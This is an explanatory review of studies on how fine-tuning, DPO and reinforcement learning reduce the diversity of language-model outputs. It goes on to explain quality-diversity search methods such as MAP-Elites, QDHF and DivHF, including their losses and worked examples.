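Karouzos and colleagues could separate the stages because the developers of Olmo 3, an open family of language models, released a copy of the model after each one, along with the training data. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that ranged from summaries and mathematics to stories and contested questions. Every version wrote 16 responses to each prompt. Apart from the base model, the versions belong to three lines of training:

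- *Think* writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its developers fine-tuned the base model on about 2.3 million worked examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then used DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
- *Instruct* answers directly. Its training starts from the fine-tuned Think model, not the base model, and continues with about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. DPO on about 260,000 pairs and reinforcement learning follow.
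- *RL-Zero* skips fine-tuning and DPO. Its six versions come from reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model.

The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks. The measure is the mean distance between sentence embeddings, and it leaves out Think's written reasoning.

| Line | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
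|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The effective number of different responses among the 16 fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 at the end of the two longer lines. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every version at a temperature of 0.6. The base model's responses would probably have been more varied at its recommended temperature of 1.0, so the percentages apply only to this comparison.

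### Narrow examples can do most of the damage

The Think line lost most of its diversity before preference training began, which is hard to explain by the preference score alone. Fine-tuning on examples uses no scores and no KL penalty. The model learns to imitate the answers it sees, and if two related models wrote all of them, it learns a narrow range of answers.

Although the Instruct line shows a 38% loss of diversity relative to the base model, its additional fine-tuning increased diversity. That fine-tuning began with a model that had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity and ended with one that had 62%, probably because the new examples came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues caution that some of the recovery may come simply from retraining a collapsed model.

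DPO then removed 23 points of diversity from Instruct and 4 from Think, or 37% and about 11% of what each had left. The researchers suggest that Think's responses were already so alike that DPO had little difference between them to work with. On a few mathematics and programming tasks, DPO made Think's outputs slightly more varied. How much DPO appears to reduce diversity can therefore depend on the training that came before it.

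The two lines differ in their starting points as well as their data, so the comparison does not prove that data alone made the difference. Writing out the reasoning does not explain why the Think models' answers were alike. When the researchers supplied an empty reasoning section to make these models answer without reasoning first, accuracy on checkable tasks fell by 8% to 32%, but diversity did not recover, except for a small rise in stories and on one set of instructions.

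Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2, shows a steadier decline. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, sampled ten responses per prompt after each of its stages and had a separate base model read them one after another. If the responses repeat each other, the last one is easy to predict from the rest. The score is

$$D = C \times a_n,$$

where $a_n$ is how much the last response still surprises the reading model, in bits per byte, and $C$ is lower when the responses are implausible on their own, so that gibberish does not count as variety. The score fell after fine-tuning, again after DPO and again after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In its best test against sets of responses that people had written to be similar or varied, the score sorted 85% correctly, compared with 90% for a measure based on embeddings. It is a usable measure but not a perfect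 one: with one reading model, it rated scrambled text as more diverse than coherent text.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found the same order in a much simpler task. The study asked models to choose among a few options with stated probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, and repeated each request 200 times. It measured error as the share of probability that would have to move for the answers to match the stated probabilities. A model that always chose A would have an error of 0.30 on the 70/30 target. For OLMo 2, the average error over five targets was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning and DPO increased the error by almost the same amount.

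Jang and colleagues also found the problem in Mistral 7B, whose developers describe fine-tuning it on examples but don't mention RLHF. Its error rose from 0.20 to 0.45. Additional training is not enough by itself to cause the problem, since a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly code, did the task as well as the original base model. The error grew with the size of the instruction-tuning update. It was smaller when the researchers added only part of the difference between OLMo 2's base and fine-tuned weights to the base weights, and it rose to 0.410 when they added 125% of the difference.

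Earlier studies disagree about which stage reduces diversity because they looked at different models and data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites a study by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story element, a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. This is unusually direct evidence that the ideas a model uses most often can come from particular training examples.

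### Why reinforcement learning alone kept so much

RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity when a preference score ranks every story, because none of its six versions had a reward for creative writing. Five learned from automatic checks of mathematics, code or instruction-following, and the sixth from a more general set of tasks.

RL-Zero also changed much less than the other lines, which makes it easier to keep the base model's variety. On school mathematics, its single-attempt accuracy stayed close to the base model's 56%, while Think reached 93%. RL-Zero was trained without a KL penalty, so a penalty cannot explain the preserved diversity.

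The kind of reward had some effect on diversity. The version trained with instruction-following checks kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while the versions trained with code tests kept 88%. In the Instruct line, the final stage of reinforcement learning removed another 37% of the base model's diversity on school mathematics, but only 5% on average. A verifiable reward can sharply reduce diversity on the tasks it covers while barely changing it on others.

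### Fewer wrong answers and fewer kinds of right ones

Some of the variety that post-training removes is not worth keeping, such as a range of wrong answers to an arithmetic problem. Karouzos and colleagues separated the removal of errors from narrowing among correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured the mean distance among all 16 responses, then among only the correct ones. For example, if the first distance falls by 0.20 and the second by 0.10, half of the loss is narrowing among correct answers and half comes from removing errors.

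| Task | Share of the loss that is narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following formatting instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The last row may be too low because embeddings are a crude way to compare programs. When the researchers compared the structure of the code instead, Think's correct HumanEval programs looked much alike, while the base model's were more varied.

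Narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one. Voting helps only if the attempts make different mistakes. With 16 samples per problem, it raised the base model's accuracy on school mathematics by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Think had at most 7 points to gain, so a fairer comparison is between an RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning, which each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The RL-Zero model had twice the variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for Think without its reasoning.

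Majority voting over a model's samples lowers accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. It lowered the accuracy of every model tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

### Better stories of fewer kinds

Stories have no correct answers, so the loss of diversity can't be divided in the same way. In paired comparisons, GPT-4.1 mini preferred stories from the final Think and Instruct models to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the final models. The RL-Zero models kept almost all of the base model's variety and won about half of their comparisons with it.

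Whether a user gains or loses from post-training depends on how much a weak but different story is worth to them. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring *effective semantic diversity*, which counts variety only among outputs that are good enough. The paper compares versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 after different kinds of post-training, including the Llama 2 chat models that Meta trained with PPO.

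Their main test used 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task described the input a function would receive but not what the function should do with it. A model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two valid programs were the same if they always returned the same outputs. This avoids relying on a language model to judge diversity. One version of the score is

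$$\frac{\text{number of different valid programs}}{32}.$$

A model that writes 8 valid programs, all different, scores 0.25. One that writes 30 valid programs with 15 different behaviours scores 0.47, even though half of its valid programs are repeats.

Shypula and colleagues found that models with preference training scored higher on diversity than base models and, on average, higher than models fine-tuned only on examples. The advantage over the fine-tuned models was large for reinforcement learning and not statistically significant for DPO. Among valid programs alone, the preference-trained models repeated themselves more, but they produced so many more valid programs that they still scored higher overall.

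The main comparisons used a second version of the score, which averages over pairs of programs. The paper's definition counts a working program and a broken one as different. Thirty-two working copies of the same program score 0, but if half of them break, the score rises to 0.52. Because this version mixes variety with unreliability, the analysis of valid programs alone is easier to interpret.

For 100 creative-writing prompts, the score for a pair of stories is

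$$q_1 \, q_2 \, (1 - s),$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the stories' quality and $s$ is their similarity, all rated by GPT-4.1 mini on a scale from 0 to 1. Preference-trained models again did best, although their stories were more alike before the adjustment for quality. The formula gives quality a lot of weight. Suppose average quality rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The product of the two qualities more than triples, so the distance between stories could fall by 69% before the score dropped at all. On those assumptions, the 63% fall in distance that Karouzos and colleagues measured for stories would count as a gain.

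The two studies therefore agree about the outputs more than their conclusions suggest. The post-trained model is better for someone who wants one usable story or many usable programs, but an editor who can spot a promising, unusual draft among poor ones may prefer the base model. The adjustment also depends on the judge, because a judge that marks down unconventional stories counts some real variety as low quality.

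### Are larger models less varied?

*NoveltyBench* reported that larger models in a family usually gave fewer distinct answers. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested whether size itself was the cause. They compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and a language model labelled eight features of every story, such as its genre, location and main character's name. The researchers measured how evenly the stories were spread across the labels.

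Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger tuned models wrote less varied ones. Asking the tuned models to write several different stories at once increased variety, and with this method the Llama models' variety stayed roughly constant across model sizes. But neither this method nor asking the tuned models to brainstorm first made their stories as varied as the base models' stories.

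Springer and colleagues attribute the reversal to how closely a model fits its fine-tuning data. In their training runs, models gave less varied stories when they predicted the fine-tuning answers better or when they saw more examples. A larger model can copy a narrow set of answers more exactly. This explanation fits the losses in the Think line. But according to Jang and colleagues, the tuned Llama and Qwen models had also gone through preference training, so the comparison between released models can't isolate how much of the pattern comes from fine-tuning.

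Shypula and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models scoring higher on effective diversity in both programs and stories. The results again differ because Shypula's measure accounts for quality, whereas Springer's counts even a dull or confused story as variety if its setting is unusual. Models with around 500 million parameters often gave the most distinct valid programs per parameter, which makes small models the best choice for generating many different programs with limited compute.

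### One answer, both sides

Think lost 78% of its diversity on prompts from PRISM, a survey dataset that includes conversations about contested topics. This could mean that the model always takes the same side or that it gives the same balanced answer every time. Embedding distances don't show which, and Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which viewpoints disappeared.

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the base and chat versions of an older model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They sampled five responses from each version to each of 434 contested yes-or-no questions, and used GPT-4 to classify the position taken. The base model mostly said yes or no. The chat model gave both sides much more often, and its position varied less between samples. Its responses were also about eleven times as long.

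In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, post-training reduced distributional pluralism and increased Overton pluralism. A reader who sees only one response may learn more about the disagreement from the chat model, although its responses overlap more in wording.

Lake and colleagues then looked for useful content that the chat model had dropped. GPT-4 rated base-model responses to 50 open-ended questions on how helpful they were and how much of their content the chat model's response covered. Base-model responses with a lot of uncovered content tended to be unhelpful. The researchers conclude that most of the apparent loss of diversity came from removing poor content and combining several answers into one.

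This is good evidence that similar responses need not contain less information. It is weaker evidence that nothing valuable disappeared, because GPT-4 may rate a rough draft as unhelpful even when the idea in it is good. Giving both sides does not always improve an answer either. For example, the dataset includes a question about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, where a balanced answer would mislead. Combining answers works for advice or explanation but not for fiction, because one story cannot have ten different plots.

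### Different models, similar answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how much switching models would help a user who finds one model repetitive. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and chose 100 for the main experiment. Each of 25 models answered all 100 requests 50 times, at a temperature of 1.0.

Within a single model, the average similarity between responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Even with a sampling method designed to increase variety, used at a temperature of 2.0, 61% of response pairs from the same model were still above 0.8. The 50 most similar responses to each request came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all come from one if every model had its own way of answering.

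Some overlaps were word for word. Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a page about success and wealth, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several identical phrases to advertise an iPhone case. The river metaphor for time was the most common here too, and a smaller group of responses compared time to a weaver.

The average similarity between models is weaker evidence of convergence than the identical phrases and mixed clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of about 0.7 even between responses with different ideas, so a score of 0.71 between two models could reflect little more than a shared topic and format. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared training data, or training on other models' outputs, may have caused the convergence, but they do not establish the cause. Their main results do not compare models before and after post-training.

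The researchers also collected 25 human ratings of each response. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less well when responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. If a reward model gives unequal scores to responses that people like equally, training magnifies the difference. Part of the weaker match is a statistical effect, because removing the best and worst responses leaves less real variation for any score to track. The correlation would therefore fall even if the reward models were equally accurate on every response.

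Repetition is easy to count in character names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues generated stories in four languages with 20 models. Without any countermeasure, two characters drawn at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if the model picked evenly from 14 names. Telling models to avoid the most common names, such as Elara and Elias, mostly moved the repetition to other names.

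### Models can also be too varied

Skobelev and colleagues compared the variety of models' answers with that of people's. Comparing a model with its base model shows what training changed, but not how much variety there should be. They calculated the chance that two independent answers to the same question match, and divided the model's figure by the human one. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do. A ratio below 1 means the model is more varied than people, which the researchers call *over-dispersion*.

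They tested four small instruction-tuned models on questions from three large opinion surveys, describing a demographic group in each prompt. Three of the models were clearly too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level.

On programming problems, the two Qwen models were more varied than the human programmers and the two Gemma models were less varied, with typical ratios of model to human variety from 0.74 to 1.64. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may consist of different mistakes rather than useful alternatives, because the human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python.

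Fine-tuning on the human answers brought all four models within 10% of the human level on all three surveys once there were more than about 3,000 examples. Fewer examples could make the match worse. For example, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before it recovered. The programming results also moved towards the human level, some from above and some from below.

A theorem explains why this has to happen if training goes well. Let $C(p)$ be the chance that two human answers match and $C(q)$ the same chance for the model. Then

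$$|C(p) - C(q)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}.$$

If the divergence between the human answers and the model's is 0.01, their chances of giving any particular answer can differ by at most 0.1. Fine-tuning on enough representative answers reduces the divergence, so it must also correct the variety of the model's answers. But correcting the variety does not necessarily reduce the divergence. If a model answers yes 70% of the time when people say yes 30% of the time, its answers are exactly as varied as people's, but its most common answer is the opposite of theirs.

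Springer and colleagues found that more fine-tuning data reduced variety, while Skobelev and colleagues found that it restored variety. The two results are compatible, because a model learns a wide range of answers from imitating a thousand survey respondents and a narrow range from imitating one or two teachers. Fine-tuning on examples can increase or reduce variety depending on how varied the examples are, and has no built-in tendency to make outputs alike.

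### When asking for the other side stops working

A narrow default matters less if users can ask for something else. Post-trained models often have information about alternatives that they rarely produce. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. They also had it answer 100 opinion questions as 100 different people and compared the combined answers with real survey results. The average error was 0.46 on the scale described above. The error was only 0.22 when they asked it once to estimate how the public would answer, so the model had more information about the range of opinion than its individual answers showed.

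Training can also damage a model's steerability, its ability to take a different side on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models towards one side of a value disagreement and tested both their default answers and their steerability. The questions covered six cultural differences, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each described an everyday decision with two reasonable actions, one for each side.

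The researchers trained separate copies of each model towards each side of each difference, which gave 12 training runs per model. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on example answers, and also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. At intervals during training, they ran three tests on questions the model had not seen:

- a neutral question, to find the model's default;
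- the same question with an instruction to answer according to one side's principle;
- the same question again, but asking which action expresses that principle.

Models passed the last two tests on a question only if they were right for both sides.

Models fine-tuned on examples began choosing the trained side by default on nearly all questions within a small part of the first pass through the data, even when they had initially leaned the other way. This carried over to subjects absent from training, such as work and family. The models lost steerability more slowly. At first they could still take either side when told to, but with more training they increasingly gave the trained answer whatever the instruction. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects, and a weaker KL penalty reduced steerability more over the same number of training steps.

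A model that does not follow the instruction might be refusing, or might no longer recognise which action fits the other side. Most failures were of the second kind, since the models usually failed the recognition test on the same questions. In a test of this connection, brief training on recognition questions raised both recognition and steerability above 90% in Llama 3.1 models that had almost completely lost both abilities.

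This quick recovery suggests that the models had not lost the concept of collectivism. They may have learned to pick the trained kind of action whenever a question had this format, without using the rest of the prompt. Their written answers support this reading, since some models that could no longer choose the opposing action from two options could still argue for it in free-form text, although further training weakened that ability too. However, the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so part of the recovery may come from practice with that wording.

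The experiment shows that a narrow default and a loss of steerability are separate problems, and that the default changed first. The brief recognition training restored steerability but left the default mostly unchanged, so in this setting a model could keep a firm default and still take the other side when asked. The experiment does not show how much steerability released models have lost, because it was deliberately extreme. Every training example in the main runs favoured one side, whereas developers of commercial models combine many goals and often also train models to follow instructions.

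## Learning a behaviour space from judgements of similarity

A preference score measures how good an output is but not what kind of output it is. Ding and colleagues propose quality diversity through human feedback (QDHF), a method that keeps a quality score and also learns from people which outputs differ. It then searches for the best output of each kind.

The search part of this idea is older than RLHF. It comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes randomly altered copies of them, and uses the more successful ones as parents of the next generation.

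### The case against pursuing the goal

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that rewarding progress towards a goal can prevent a search from reaching it. Its everyday example is the finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls their fingers apart. To escape, the person must first push their fingers together, which looks like a step backwards. A search that scored each move by the distance between the fingers would reject this step. Lehman and Stanley call such problems deceptive and the useful intermediate steps stepping stones. It is harder to know in advance which steps to reward when the goal is more ambitious.

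Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. It needs a *behaviour space*, in which each candidate has a position and distance stands for a difference that matters. The novelty of a candidate $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

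The neighbours come from the current population and from a permanent record of candidates that were very novel when they first appeared. The record makes the search less likely to return to behaviours it has already explored.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in mazes with dead ends close to the exit. They defined a robot's behaviour as the place where it finished. One search rewarded robots for finishing near the exit, and the other, novelty search, rewarded them for finishing somewhere new. On the harder maze, novelty search found a robot that could reach the exit in 39 of its 40 runs. The search that rewarded closeness to the exit succeeded in 3, and a search that chose parents at random succeeded in 4. In a second test, with two-legged robots, novelty search produced walkers that covered an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for a search that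 rewarded distance.

Lehman and Stanley designed the maze to be deceptive, and novelty search also depended on its walls. When they removed two outer walls, letting robots wander into empty space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and the goal-driven search in 2. Outside the maze there are endless new places to finish, and reaching them doesn't help a robot find the exit. Text is more like the maze with those walls removed, because there are endless strings nobody has written before and nearly all of them are gibberish. Lehman and Stanley warn against treating their results as proof that novelty search is better. They suggest using it to find rough solutions and then using an objective to refine them.

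In another experiment, they ran novelty search with the robot's distance from the exit as the only measure of behaviour, so two robots in opposite corners counted as the same if they were equally far from it. Successful runs fell from 39 out of 40 to 11. A preference score likewise treats different outputs as the same if they score equally.

### Competing only with similar solutions

Novelty alone does not make a solution good. Lehman and Stanley's *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (2011) describes how a search only for new body shapes would produce many virtual creatures that cannot move. Rewarding speed as well would favour the bodies best suited to it. If a cheetah and an ant competed on speed, the search would discard the ant's way of walking, however well it works for an ant.

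The researchers compared each creature only with those most like it in shape. A creature earned one reward for having an unusual body and another for outperforming its nearest neighbours. This kept more kinds of working creature in one run, but the fastest were slower than when every creature competed with all the others. A population of fixed size that explores many body shapes has fewer attempts to improve each one.

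Pugh, Soros and Stanley call such methods *quality diversity* (QD). In *Quality Diversity* (2016), they define the task as dividing the whole behaviour space into niches and finding the best possible solution in each. All niches count equally, including those where even the best solution is poor. This separates QD from methods that look for several high-scoring solutions and ignore the regions between them.

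### MAP-Elites, step by step

Both of the methods that learn diversity from human judgements were tested with MAP-Elites, the QD algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into intervals produces a grid, the *archive*, with room for one solution per cell. The algorithm then works as follows:

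1. Generate some random solutions and measure the performance and features of each. Put each one in the cell that matches its features, keeping only the best if several belong in the same cell.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make an altered copy of its solution.
3. Measure the copy's performance and features.
4. If the copy's cell is empty, store the copy there. If not, replace the occupant only if the copy performs better.
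5. Return to step 2 until the time or computing budget runs out.

An altered copy can land in a different cell from its parent. A tall, slow robot may have a shorter descendant that is the fastest of its height, so the archive preserves stepping stones without anyone having to identify them. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of some of their best solutions, the lineages often passed through many distant parts of the grid. In the same experiment, which evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns, MAP-Elites also found a better single network than an algorithm that searched only for the best one. Mouret and Clune describe these data as preliminary.

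A developer who instead adds a bonus for a neglected feature to the score may get too much of that feature. Mouret and Clune give the example of soft robots, whose evolved designs rarely used a stiff material resembling bone. A bonus for bone could produce robots with far too much of it, and nobody knew beforehand how much was useful. If the amount of bone is an axis of the archive, the search returns the best robot it can find for each amount.

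### A four-cell archive

Take a search for pictures of a bear in a national park, with two features that each have two values. Each number is the score of the best picture found so far:

| | Rocky landscape | Green landscape |
|---|---|---|
| Large bear | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Small bear | 0.70 | empty |

The *QD score* is the sum of the stored solutions' scores, with an empty cell counting as zero, so here it is 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.70 = 2.45. *Coverage*, the share of cells with a solution, is 75%. Ordinary optimisation would keep only the picture that scored 0.90.

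If the search now produces a small bear among rocks that scores 0.75, it replaces the one that scored 0.70, and the QD score rises to 2.50. The search discards another large bear among rocks that scores 0.88 because its cell already holds a better picture, even though it scores higher than the pictures in the other cells. The search keeps a small bear on grass that scores only 0.30 because its cell is empty, and the QD score rises to 2.80.

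That poor picture adds three times as much to the QD score as raising the best picture from 0.90 to a perfect 1.00 would. The score also doesn't show how quality is distributed, since four pictures at 0.6125 each would give the original 2.45 too. Coverage ignores quality altogether. An empty cell doesn't always mean the search has failed, because some combinations of features may be impossible.

MAP-Elites is now used well beyond robotics. According to Loria's *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Meta used it to find adversarial prompts for Llama 3, and Google used it in AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for new mathematical results.

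### Choosing the axes

MAP-Elites requires features that a program can measure. Height and weight are easy to measure, but a formula for what makes two stories different kinds of story is much harder to write.

Using every feature that might matter is impractical. With 50 intervals per feature, two features give 2,500 cells and five give 312.5 million. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, identify this exponential growth as the main drawback of MAP-Elites. Their version limits the archive's size by dividing the space into a chosen number of regions instead of a full grid. But a few thousand regions still divide a high-dimensional space only coarsely.

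The choice of features also affects how well the search works. Pugh and colleagues compare two ways to describe a robot's journey through a maze. The robot's finishing position is *aligned* with quality, because a search that keeps reaching new positions will eventually reach the exit. The directions it faced along the way are unaligned, because a search could try every combination of them without getting any robot out. In the group's earlier experiments, unaligned features often slowed the discovery of good solutions. Most kinds of variety that people find interesting are unaligned, so features that perfectly matched human judgements of difference could still be poor at leading the search to good solutions. Pugh and colleagues suggest running the search on two sets of features at once, one chosen to capture interesting variety and the other to help find good solutions.

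Software can also find the features without human help. Cully (2019), in *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors*, compresses the data that a robot collects into a few numbers, which serve as the features. The resulting behaviours resembled ones found with hand-written features. But compression preserves whatever varies most in the data, which may not be what people care about. If a batch of bear pictures varies mainly in brightness, brightness will probably become a feature. Ding and colleagues add that such features describe the solutions the search has already found, and may be of little use for finding new and better ones.

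### From similarity judgements to a map

QDHF fills this gap with human judgements, just as RLHF used them to replace hand-written rewards. People can recognise what makes two pictures different even when they cannot write it down. Ding and colleagues, including Lehman and Clune, first posted the method in October 2023 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024.

A person sees three items and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. This *similarity judgement* does not involve rating the items' quality.

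The method turns the answers into a map in two stages. An existing program first converts each item into a list of numbers. For pictures, this program is CLIP, a model that matches images with text and produces 512 numbers per picture. A linear projection then reduces these to two coordinates, each a weighted sum of the 512 numbers. Training changes only the weights in these sums.

If the person says that item 2 is more like item 1 than item 3 is, the *triplet loss* is

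$$L = \max\big(0,\; m + D(1,2) - D(1,3)\big),$$

where $D$ is the distance between two items on the map and $m$ is a fixed margin. The loss is zero once item 3 is farther from item 1 than item 2 is, by at least $m$. Without a margin, a useless map that put every item at the same point would have a loss of zero.

A smaller case shows how the weights change. Let each picture have only two numbers, brightness and bear size, and let the map have one axis. Picture 2 shows a bear of the same size as picture 1 but is one unit darker. Picture 3 is as bright as picture 1, but its bear is one unit smaller. The person says that picture 2 is more like picture 1. With a margin of 0.2, and updates that move each weight by 0.2, training goes like this:

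| | Weight on brightness | Weight on size | D(1,2) | D(1,3) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After one update | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| After two updates | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |

Before training, the loss is 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.5. One update puts the distances in the right order, but the gap between them is only 0.1, so some loss remains. After the second update, the gap exceeds the margin and this judgement has no further effect on the weights. The axis now depends mostly on the size of the bear. When MAP-Elites divides it into cells, large and small bears will tend to land in different cells, while a bright and a dark picture of the same bear are more likely to compete for the same cell.

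### Redrawing the map during the search

The first solutions a search produces are random and usually poor. A map based on them may separate kinds of failure, such as robots that fall forwards and robots that fall backwards, but be useless for telling good walkers apart.

QDHF therefore collects judgements in four equal rounds. In a search of 1,000 iterations, it updates the projection at iterations 1, 100, 250 and 500. The later rounds use solutions from the current archive. After each update, the search restarts from its current solutions, placed according to the new projection. If two solutions that had separate cells now share one, only the better is kept. Ding and colleagues also tested a simpler version, QDHF-Base, which learns the projection only once, from random solutions.

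Software, rather than people, judged similarity during these searches. In the robot tasks, a program answered according to a known correct measure of distance. In the image task, the answers came from DreamSim, a model that other researchers had trained on human judgements of about 20,000 sets of three images. The projection needed 200 simulated answers for a maze task, 1,000 for a robotic arm and 10,000 for images. A laboratory could quite easily pay people for a few hundred judgements per task, but paying for 10,000 in every search would be expensive.

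### What two coordinates can hold

Ding and colleagues argue that having few axes is useful beyond making the grid convenient, because compressing 512 numbers into two forces the projection to drop most of the information about a picture and keep what best predicts people's answers.

A two-dimensional map works only if people's sense of difference has roughly two dimensions. On a flat map, no more than three points can all be equally far from one another. If people find a comic, a tragic, a romantic and a frightening story all equally different from one another, any map of the four will place some pairs closer together than others. More learned coordinates would help, but each one increases the number of cells.

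The axes also need not correspond to anything with a name. The triplet loss depends only on distances, which stay the same when the whole map is rotated. In the maze task, the map QDHF learned was a rotated version of the real maze. The pictures of bears did show recognisable trends along the axes, in the bear's size and the type of landscape, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

### Diversity from Human Feedback

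Eight days before QDHF appeared, another group posted a method with almost the same aim. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a journal version of that work, calls the method DivHF. A person again sees three items, but picks the most similar pair and the most different pair.

Three items form three pairs, so naming the most similar and most different pairs ranks all three. A DivHF answer therefore picks one of six possible orders, whereas a QDHF answer picks one of two. DivHF's training uses only part of this extra information, since its loss compares the most similar pair with the most different one and leaves out the middle pair. Wang and colleagues chose the two extremes because people find them easier to identify.

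Any two of the three pairs have an item in common. Call it item 1, so that items 1 and 2 are the most similar pair and items 1 and 3 the most different. DivHF gives this answer the probability

$$P = \frac{e^{\lambda s(1,2)}}{e^{\lambda s(1,2)} + e^{\lambda s(1,3)}},$$

where $s$ is the similarity of two items' positions, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probability. The loss is $-\log P$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use, with similarities of pairs in place of scores of responses.

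With $\lambda = 5$ and starting similarities of 0.2 for items 1 and 2 and 0.5 for items 1 and 3, the model gives the person's answer a probability of 18%, and the loss is 1.70. If training changes the similarities to 0.6 and 0.4, the probability rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. This loss never reaches zero, unlike the triplet loss, so a judgement that the map already predicts well still has a small effect on training.

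### How the two designs differ

| | QDHF | DivHF |
|---|---|---|
| Question about three items | Which of two is more like the first? | Which pair is most alike, and which most different? |
| Loss | Triplet loss with a margin | Bradley-Terry-style loss |
| Model that places items | Linear projection of existing features | Neural network that reads a robot's movements over time |
| When judgements arrive | In four rounds during the search | All before the search |
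| Judgements in the robot tests | 200 or 1,000, simulated | 25,000, simulated |

Most of these choices are interchangeable. DivHF's loss could train QDHF's projection, and DivHF could collect its judgements in rounds. The large difference in the number of judgements is partly because a network that must extract the relevant features from a sequence of movements has much more to learn than a weighted sum.

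The two losses treat disagreement differently. If 60% of people say that item 2 is closer to item 1 and 40% say item 3, the average triplet loss is lowest when the gap between the two distances equals the margin, and the same is true for a 90/10 split. A map fitted with this loss therefore shows which answer the majority gave, but not how large the majority was. Under DivHF's loss, the best gap in similarity is $\ln(p/(1-p))/\lambda$, where $p$ is the majority's share, so it is more than five times larger for a 90/10 split than for 60/40. These results assume that the map can fit each set of three items separately, which a linear projection onto two axes cannot do.

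Neither method records who gave each answer. Both fit one map to everybody's judgements, so readers who disagree about which stories are alike would get the same cells. Wang and colleagues list differences between people as a problem for future work.

### A score that decides less

QDHF and DivHF replace the hand-written measure of diversity in a QD algorithm but keep its single quality score. In the image task, that score is CLIP's estimate of how well a picture matches the prompt. A version for written responses would probably use a reward model, which would have the weaknesses of any score that pools people's preferences.

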